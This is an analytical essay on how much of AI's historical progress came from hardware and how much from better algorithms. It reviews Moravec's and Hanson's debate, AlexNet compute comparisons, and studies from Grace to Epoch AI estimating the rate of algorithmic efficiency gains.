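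The hundred-thousandfold figure follows from Moravec's doubling times of two years until 1980 and 18 months in the 1980s. The price of a machine of roughly 1 MIPS fell by less, a factor of 10,000, from $10 million to $1,000 by 1990. By either figure, a constant budget per program would have bought thousands of times more computing than AI programs had.

To show that progress resumed, Moravec describes what programs could do on computers of different speeds. A robot vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Good optical character readers appeared at around 10 MIPS, using rules that programmers wrote by hand, and readers that learned typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebraic conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

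The third premise has the least support. Moravec gives no measure of AI's progress between 1960 and 1990, so his claim that it stalled rests only on his own judgment as an experienced roboticist.

Chess is the most useful part of the argument because it serves as a rough comparison group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity. Some of these were Control Data and Cray computers being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI supposedly stood still, from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. (On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent in games between them.) Moravec attributes the improvement to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that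 programs could examine.

### How much computing early AI used

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) seems to contradict the second premise. Its addendum on learning systems from 1959 to 2012 found that their training compute doubled about every two years, and that AI's funding crises hardly affected this growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 21 months, based on 19 systems from between 1952 and 2010. At that rate, training compute grew about 120,000-fold over Moravec's thirty years, as much as the power of computers in general.

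Both accounts can be right, because training compute is speed multiplied by time. The trend line from Sevilla and colleagues passes through about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP in 1960 and 8 × 10¹⁰ in 1990. If every operation took one instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed less than a second for the first amount and about a day for the second. Researchers could therefore have obtained the whole increase by running their programs longer.

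The data are also sparse, with nineteen systems covering 58 years, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older estimates. Both datasets leave out expert systems, which applied rules written by people and attracted much of AI's funding in this period.

Moravec's flat line therefore still describes researchers' machines, but it explains less of AI's slow progress than it seemed to. If learning programs were using 120,000 times as much computing by 1990, either AI did not stall as badly as Moravec thought or something other than a lack of computing power held it back.

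### Hanson's objections

The journal published the paper with comments, and the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered for progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best computer any researcher had, Moravec needed to show that this computer had not become faster either. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

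Moravec replied from experience that the Connection Machines had been little help. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS because the processors communicated too slowly. Two ordinary workstations would have been as fast. AI research as a whole had never had enough funding for a real supercomputer, and some of the field's leaders had taught their students that they didn't need one.

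On firing researchers, Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would put them about seven years ahead, but guessed that the political fallout would cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that the favored sites would still have ten times as much computing as before. Moravec then worked out a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The model keeps the total computing budget the same as researchers leave.

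| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year when the hardware is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

Moravec did not spend the saved salaries, but spending them on computers too would bring the dates forward by only about another year. Concentrating resources saves so little time because hardware improves so fast in the model. If price-performance instead doubled every 1.7 years, as it has recently for AI chips, a hundredfold concentration would bring the dates forward by 11 years.

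Moravec did not expect ten researchers to succeed by year 14, because they would have to make all the discoveries themselves, and discoveries depend partly on luck and so require "enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how fast a given number of people and computers make discoveries. Without one, it could not identify the best mix. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

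This exchange greatly weakened the original claim. Moravec conceded that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", and argued only that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

By Moravec's rating of 150 MIPS, a Cray-1 with enough memory could have completed EQP's search in 12 days in 1976, 20 years before EQP found its proof. Either AI researchers could not get a Cray-1 for 12 days or nobody had yet written the program, and only the first explanation supports Moravec.

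More recent history suggests that the best-equipped researchers matter most. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate class of very large models that began in late 2015. It includes AlphaGo and GPT-3, which arguably influenced the field more than anything a typical laboratory trained in those years.

Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast computers. These researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. A link between speed and progress in the first group was therefore no reason to expect one in other fields.

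Moravec replied that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to program only the conscious surface of thought, when most of intelligence is unconscious and needs both fast computers and vast amounts of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge, but never got a direct answer. Language models have since shown that it can. They acquire knowledge by training on text, so a problem that looked limited by knowledge turned out to need enormous amounts of computing. It also needed text that mostly did not exist in digital form in 1998.

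Another commenter, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, called speed only one of the necessary conditions. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s aimed to build machines that performed logical inferences very quickly, and Duch thought it achieved little. The project is a reasonable counterexample to the idea that faster hardware was sufficient, although its machines were much slower than those that later succeeded with other methods.

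### Training AlexNet on older computers

AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, allows a more precise test. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had 60 million parameters and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its success persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning.

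Training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. *AI and compute* estimates that the training used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations, or 5 × 10¹⁷ based on the cards' running time. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gets 6.5 × 10¹⁷ by assuming more operations per image. The table uses the lowest estimate and each machine's best sustained speed.

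| Machine | Year | Sustained FLOP/s | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-MIPS workstation | 1980s | 10⁶ at most | at least 15,000 years |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 1.38 × 10⁸ | 108 years |
| Cray Y-MP | 1988 | 2.14 × 10⁹ | 7 years |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.07 × 10¹² | 5 days |
| Two GTX 580s | 2012 | about 10¹² | 5 to 6 days |

A Cray-1 that started work in 1976 would finish in 2084. The network also wouldn't fit in its memory. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up 240 megabytes, 30 times the Cray-1's 8 megabytes. A program could have fetched them from disk in pieces, but that would have slowed the computation further. The evidence for the 1970s and 1980s therefore strongly supports the claim that faster hardware was necessary.

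The hardware explanation holds up less well for the 1990s. In theory, ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet as quickly as the two graphics cards did, 15 years earlier. It probably could not have reached its Linpack speed on this task, because it is difficult to divide the training of one small network among thousands of processors. But at a tenth of that speed, it would still have finished in about seven weeks. So fast enough hardware existed, but it cost tens of millions of dollars, and the US government had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons.

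AlexNet also relied on a data set and a training method that did not exist in 1997, so giving an AI laboratory ASCI Red that year would not have produced it. AlexNet's training photographs came from ImageNet, which researchers began assembling only in the late 2000s, when the web held enough digital pictures and they could pay thousands of people online to label them. Researchers had trained networks by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting parameters to reduce errors, since the 1980s, and had used convolutional networks like AlexNet to read handwritten digits by 1989. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from simply memorizing the examples, dates from 2012.

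Fast hardware also helps researchers find such methods, because they can run more experiments in the same time. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) lists this among the links between hardware and algorithms. At five and a half days per run, researchers with one pair of graphics cards could test 66 versions of AlexNet in a year, while a Y-MP would have taken seven years to test one. A discovery therefore needs more computing than a single training run uses.

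Most learning systems before AlexNet used far less computing than the best hardware of their time could provide. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to early systems ends in 2010 at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a Cray-1 could have completed in 17 days. AlexNet used more than 2,000 times as much. Until shortly before 2012, a typical milestone in machine learning needed no more computing than a well-funded user could have bought in the 1970s, so the speed of the fastest computers cannot have determined the pace of progress.

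### Chess, Go, weather and oil wells

Moravec named oil exploration alongside chess as an exception, a field rich enough to keep using large computers. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power in both fields and in three others.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
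|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

In every field, steady progress required exponential growth in computing. If that relationship is causal, halving the growth rate of computing immediately halves its contribution to progress, even though computers keep getting faster.

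The percentages in the third column do not establish how much of the progress came from hardware, although Thompson and colleagues treat them that way. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be closely correlated. In the weather data, the calendar year alone explains 98 percent of the variation in computing power. The fit would therefore look almost as good if steady improvements in satellites or equations had caused most of the improvement in forecasts.

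The oil result shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of two trends. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per factor of ten should have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. In the analysis, this gain is offset by drilling getting harder, which lowers the success rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. At that rate, a company with a 70 percent success rate and a fixed computer would stop finding oil within five years. BP is also the only company of the four studied whose data Thompson and colleagues considered usable.

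The researchers know that correlated trends do not prove causation, so they rely mainly on engineering tests. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a model for two hours instead of the usual one and check whether its forecasts improve before they ask for a computer twice as fast. The researchers also point out that organizations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, presumably because they work. These are good reasons to believe that computing improved the results, but they do not establish that it accounts for 88 or 94 percent of the improvement.

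For chess, running the same program on faster hardware allows a better estimate. Programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while their computing power grew tenfold about every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, computing would account for 90 percent of the progress. But that figure comes from comparing old programs on old machines with new programs on new machines, so it includes some of the gain from better programs. IBM's Deep Blue team expected 200 points from a tenfold speedup alone, which would lower the share to 74 percent. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that a 2008 hardware upgrade on a Swedish rating list implied at most 30 points per doubling of processor speed, or 100 per tenfold increase, which would lower the share to at most 37 percent.

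Even these shares may be too high, because Thompson and colleagues measure computing in chess by positions examined per second, which rises with faster code as well as faster hardware.

They also cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov with special-purpose chips. Deep Blue's hardware was therefore necessary only for the methods its designers knew. Later programmers found better methods partly by playing huge numbers of test games on fast machines, so hardware may have been necessary indirectly.

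### Grace's six fields

Grace looked at logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. The study's main finding was that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Hardware's share of total progress was therefore between half and two thirds. (A reader could easily take the figures to mean that algorithms were responsible for 50 to 100 percent of all progress.)

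The estimate is rougher than the range suggests. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year. A stone is the unit of handicap, worth roughly 100 Elo points. Each doubling of computing added about 100 points, though less at higher levels. If hardware doubled every two years, it would explain half of the progress, which matches Grace's estimate. But Thompson and colleagues found that the computing used by Go programs had doubled every year since 1990, because teams also used more processors. At that rate, computing could explain nearly all of the progress. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether "hardware" means only better chips or also includes buying more computing.

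Some cases fall well outside the range. Between 1970 and 1995, better hardware made simulations of magnetic materials about a thousand times faster, and better algorithms made them another ten million times faster. Grace warns that such examples often come from people who want to show how fast their field is moving, and trusts competitions more because their organizers choose the problems in advance. Satisfiability solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but they improved much faster on problems that an expert picked afterward to illustrate progress.

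The biggest limitation of Grace's study for AI forecasting is that it did not separate the effects of hardware and algorithms in machine learning. It reported steeply diminishing gains in machine learning accuracy, apart from some then-recent progress in vision. The study appeared in 2013, just as deep learning was becoming the dominant approach, and AI Impacts later cautioned that it did not reflect the faster progress since then.

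Dividing the credit for progress between hardware and algorithms also assumes that the two work separately. Brundage notes that some software innovations are useful because they let a program run on more processors at once. Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves in Go by playing out many random games, greatly improved Go programs from 2006 and gave their developers a reason to use supercomputers. Assigning that gain to either one would be arbitrary.

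### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision tried to program expert knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but progress slowed, and simpler systems that relied on search or learning overtook them as computers got cheaper.

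Sara Hooker, then at Google, proposed a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks spent decades out of favor partly because ordinary processors were poor at the parallel arithmetic they need. The video game industry then funded the development of GPUs, which happened to be good at it. Hooker worries that chips specialized for today's networks will make it harder to test different approaches fairly.

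Both essays treat hardware as decisive. If Sutton is right, the total amount of computing is a good guide to AI progress, because general methods will be able to use it. Hooker's argument implies that a forecast should also consider the type of chip, since a trend in MIPS or FLOP/s can leave out the hardware change that matters.

AlexNet gives some idea of how much the type of chip mattered. Each of its GPUs had a peak speed about eight times that of a desktop processor of the time, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. *AI and compute* assumes that training reaches 33 percent of peak on a GPU and 17 percent on an ordinary processor, which raises the advantage to about 16-fold. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, GPUs brought AlexNet forward by about eight years. That is a long time, but much shorter than the decades that neural networks spent out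 of favor. Hooker's explanation probably accounts for part of the delay, and the general slowness of computers and the lack of data probably account for much of the rest.

Sutton's critics have mostly disputed the idea that computing is sufficient. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still supply much of the intelligence in these systems. AlexNet's convolutional layers, for example, apply the same small filters across a picture because its designers knew that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, argued the same year that Sutton's examples favor problems with plentiful data, such as games, where a program can generate as much experience as it needs. Sutton's essay is more persuasive about which methods last than about whether computing alone produces them.

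### Who decided how much computing AI got

None of this evidence isolates the effect of chip prices on AI, because researchers' budgets also changed. According to Moravec, falling budgets per program canceled out thirty years of better hardware. After 2012, budgets rose. *AI and compute* found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold in about five years, when a two-year doubling time would have produced only sevenfold growth. It attributes the increase mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

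A forecaster in 1960 who expected AI programs to keep up with the improvement in computers would have overestimated their speed in 1990 by a factor of about 100,000. A forecaster who applied the same rule to the largest training runs in 2012 would have underestimated the computation they used by a factor of about 40,000 by 2018. Computing power may well have determined how fast AI advanced for much of this history, but funding decisions affected how much of it AI researchers could use at least as much as chip design did.

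## Separating hardware from better algorithms

Since Grace's 2013 study, researchers have tried several ways to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms in machine learning. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.3× to 10× a year, which would compound over five years to gains of about 4× and 100,000×, respectively.

### Shares of effective compute

Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year.

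When quantities multiply, the logarithms of their growth rates add, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×, and

compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59 percent

Cheaper chips account for only 15 percent of that growth on a log scale, since performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year and ln 1.49 is 0.40. Higher spending accounts for most of the rest of compute's share.

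The 3× is an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives 5× a year for training compute, but its range for algorithms is 2× to 6×. The shares for several rates are:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Share from cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.5× | 80% | 20% |
| 2× | 10× | 70% | 17% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 15% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% | 12% |
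| 10× | 50× | 41% | 10% |

Compute's total share depends heavily on the algorithmic estimate, but the share from cheaper chips stays between a tenth and a fifth.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms to get 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10×. Its total is lower than 15× because it uses a ten-year average for investment, while spending on training has recently grown 3.5× a year. Over ten years, the difference between 10× and 15× annual growth compounds to a factor of 58.

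These shares only measure how much each factor grew. They would show what happens when one factor stops growing only if the growth of the others didn't depend on it.

### Training to a fixed result

The most direct method is to choose a result and measure how much training compute newer methods need to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later open-source image classifiers until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year.

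They thought the true gain could be larger. AlexNet was tuned for this level of accuracy, while later networks were designed to reach higher accuracy. The copy of AlexNet used in the comparison probably also started training from better initial settings than the original. The estimate also left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping GPUs busier.

A measure of algorithmic progress that excludes gains from lower precision and better utilization is more useful for forecasting, because a forecast would otherwise count those gains twice. Trends in chip speed usually include lower precision already, and estimates of training compute already include utilization.

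Hernandez and Brown first wanted to know what an elite team in 2012 could have done with far more computing power, but nobody can observe that. A fixed-result test only partly replaces that comparison, because it measures progress on a task that is easy for later models. The test also needs an older method that reached the same result, so it can't measure progress since 2012 on what the best models do now, which no 2012 network comes close to doing.

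### Fitting a formula to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula that predicts an image classifier's performance from its training compute and its year. If a year of newer methods improves performance as much as tripling the compute, algorithmic efficiency is growing 3× a year. In their data, efficiency doubled every 9 months, or grew 2.5× a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.4× to 10×. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7× a year is within that range.

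Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred formula predicts a model's loss, its error in predicting text:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

Here N is the effective number of parameters and D is the effective amount of training text. Each is the actual amount multiplied by its own efficiency, which grows exponentially with time. The fit gives values for the two rates of efficiency growth and for α and β, which describe how much a bigger model and more text help.

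Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 percent range 4.5 to 14.3), which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The safety report's 2× to 6× also comes from a 2024 study and is probably the same estimate, so it should not count as independent support. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a far wider range for this estimate, 1.5× to 64×, after an update to the data.

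The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms if extended across 2014 to 2023. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But no comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation.

Ho and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributed to the reduction in error, rather than to the growth in effective compute. They used Shapley values, which average how much each factor lowers the predicted error over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, more compute produced 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. Its share was 59 percent between typical networks of 2012 and 2016, and 93 percent between a 2018 language model and GPT-3. The researchers found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed,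 and compute's share most likely rose because developers increased compute much faster after 2018.

### Removing one innovation at a time

A regression estimates total progress without identifying which innovations produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations by varying one component of a small language model at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network represents word order, and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss.

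Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network, because the gains overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) raises the total to 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

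Repeating the comparison at different sizes explained much of the gap. Nearly all language models today are transformers, a 2017 design that replaced long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). The transformer's advantage grows with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage.

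A better balance between parameters and training text, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, contributes a 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else contributes 2.6-fold. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year since 2012. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations give only about a 20-fold gain, or 1.3× a year.

Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year without inventing anything. Its efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

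The experiments used small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the size of that advantage in 2023 is much less certain.

### Tracking the price of a fixed score

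*The Price of Progress* estimates the efficiency of running models rather than training them. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. To limit the effect of changing profit margins, it looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost.

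On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6× a year. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves 3.2× a year from better algorithms, with a 90 percent range of 1.5× to 6.8×. A mathematics test gives 3.3×.

Those figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including every open-weight model lowers the GPQA figure to 0.85×, which would mean algorithms were getting worse, and the mathematics figure to 1.9×. The restriction is reasonable for someone who always buys the best available model, but it favors models that improved.

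The hardware adjustment is also rough. The factor of 1.43 is a long-run average, but AI chips' performance per dollar roughly doubled each year from mid-2024. If providers' hardware had improved that fast, algorithms would account for only 2.3×. Providers probably didn't replace their chips that quickly, so 2.3× is likely a low estimate.

The rate of progress also depends on the score. Among open and closed models together, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

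### Estimates from 2026

Regressions usually assume that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) instead estimated a separate efficiency for each major developer, using the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5× a year.

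Differences between models were larger than that. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A trend based on a few models can therefore mostly reflect which models were sampled.

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explained 77 percent of the best model's score at the start of the period and 88 percent at the end. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because they seem to overestimate how much compute grew. They report that the compute behind the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and even Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 600 times as much.

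Better algorithms mattered more for models below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. So developers set new records mainly by using more compute, and better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match old records.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han measured the effects of model design and training data separately. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations of design and text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest design improved it 3.7-fold.

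Multiplying these gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the newest design and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold in six years. The gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show many of the benefits that large models get.

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a much higher best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×. His estimate includes post-training, the later phases that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Most other estimates largely miss these gains. Ho lists several recent studies with central estimates between 3× and 20×, but some of their methods are very fragile. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that monthly gain over a year would give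 an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

Ho also raises a good objection to the 10× figure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times as efficient, but their designs are not that different.

The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates. The ranges are not directly comparable because some cover 80 percent of the probability and others cover 90 or 95 percent.

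| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1× | – |
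| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models on GPQA Diamond, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training to an MMLU-Pro score, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | – |
| Patel and Han | Small models, new designs and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Why the split is hard to identify

Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers in the same years, so a regression has few cases where one changed without the other. Developers also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimate. For example, a company with excellent methods might stop at a modest amount of training text because its model is already the best. Less text would then go with better methods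 in the data, so extra text would appear to help less than it does. The regression would attribute the difference to the passage of time, which is counted as algorithmic progress.

The bias could be large. The benefit of more text, β, is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed methods but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. The estimated rate of progress, measured as a logarithm, is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the rate may be nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.12×.

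A correction that large seems unlikely, because at 1.12× a year, algorithms would have improved only about 3.4-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a 7.9-fold gain even in tiny models. Whitfill also notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and that the bias would go the other way if the companies with the best methods use the most text.

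Hardware and algorithms affect each other, so even perfect data would not fully separate their contributions. Two of the links that Brundage describes fit E = A × C: faster hardware lets the same algorithm reach a higher level of performance, and faster hardware and better software can each make the same task run faster. The effects of parallel software and extra experiments do not fit the formula. If new software makes it practical to train on 100,000 chips instead of 1,000, the gain is counted as compute (C), although programmers made it possible. A better algorithm found by running more experiments is counted as a gain in efficiency (A), although the extra computing helped produce it.

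A small change to the formula shows why this matters for a forecast. Suppose that

A = B × C^s

where B is the part of efficiency that improves regardless of compute, and s is how strongly efficiency depends on compute. The dependence could come from extra experiments or from methods, like the transformer, that pay off more at large scale. If s is 0, all of a 3× yearly gain in efficiency is independent of compute. If s is 0.68, growth in compute of 5× a year produces the whole 3×, since 5^0.68 is 3. Both values fit the same record of past growth, and so does anything in between.

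The forecasts agree as long as compute keeps growing 5× a year. They separate if spending levels off and compute grows only as fast as chip price-performance, at 1.49× a year:

| Dependence on compute, s | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5× | 1,800-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.1× | 290-fold |
| 0.68 | 2.0× | 29-fold |

Nobody has measured s for AI research as a whole. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the total gain they estimate, on a logarithmic scale, to methods that work better at larger scale, which suggests that s is well above zero. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore also assume a lower rate of algorithmic progress.

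Changes in data quality make it even harder to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues' regression can't test this because it can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Patel and Han's experiment supports Millidge for small models. They expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Most of the collections they tested also come from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so much.

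Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one, can make efficiency gains look much bigger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance and needed about 3 percent of its training compute. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's training would record a 33-fold efficiency gain. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so distillation helps others catch up without reducing the compute needed to train a better frontier model.

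In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests that distillation also explains most of the fall in inference prices.

Byrnes also warns about double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, and its utilization drops from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, and the company may record the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. An outsider who multiplies the new number of chips by 60 percent utilization has already counted that gain as compute.

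Byrnes separates hardware from algorithms in one case, the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes divides this reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. The hardware factor comes from a measured trend, but the other three are guesses, and any three numbers that multiply to 100 would fit the total equally well.

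### When two estimates disagree

Many of the disagreements arise because the estimates measure different things. Before choosing between estimates or averaging them, a forecaster should check whether each one concerns training or inference, what scale of model it covers, and whether it includes data, post-training and distillation. For example, *The Price of Progress* and Ho and colleagues both arrive at about 3× a year, but the first figure is for running small models cheaply and the second is for training models to predict text, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

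The forecast should then use the estimate that best matches its question. A fixed-result or price estimate that includes distillation suits a forecast of when a small company will be able to afford today's abilities. A forecast of how good the best model will be should use an estimate that comes from large models and excludes distillation. None of the sources measures this directly, so Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1× and Ho and colleagues' 2.7× are reasonable starting points for the main phase of training, with an allowance for post-training.

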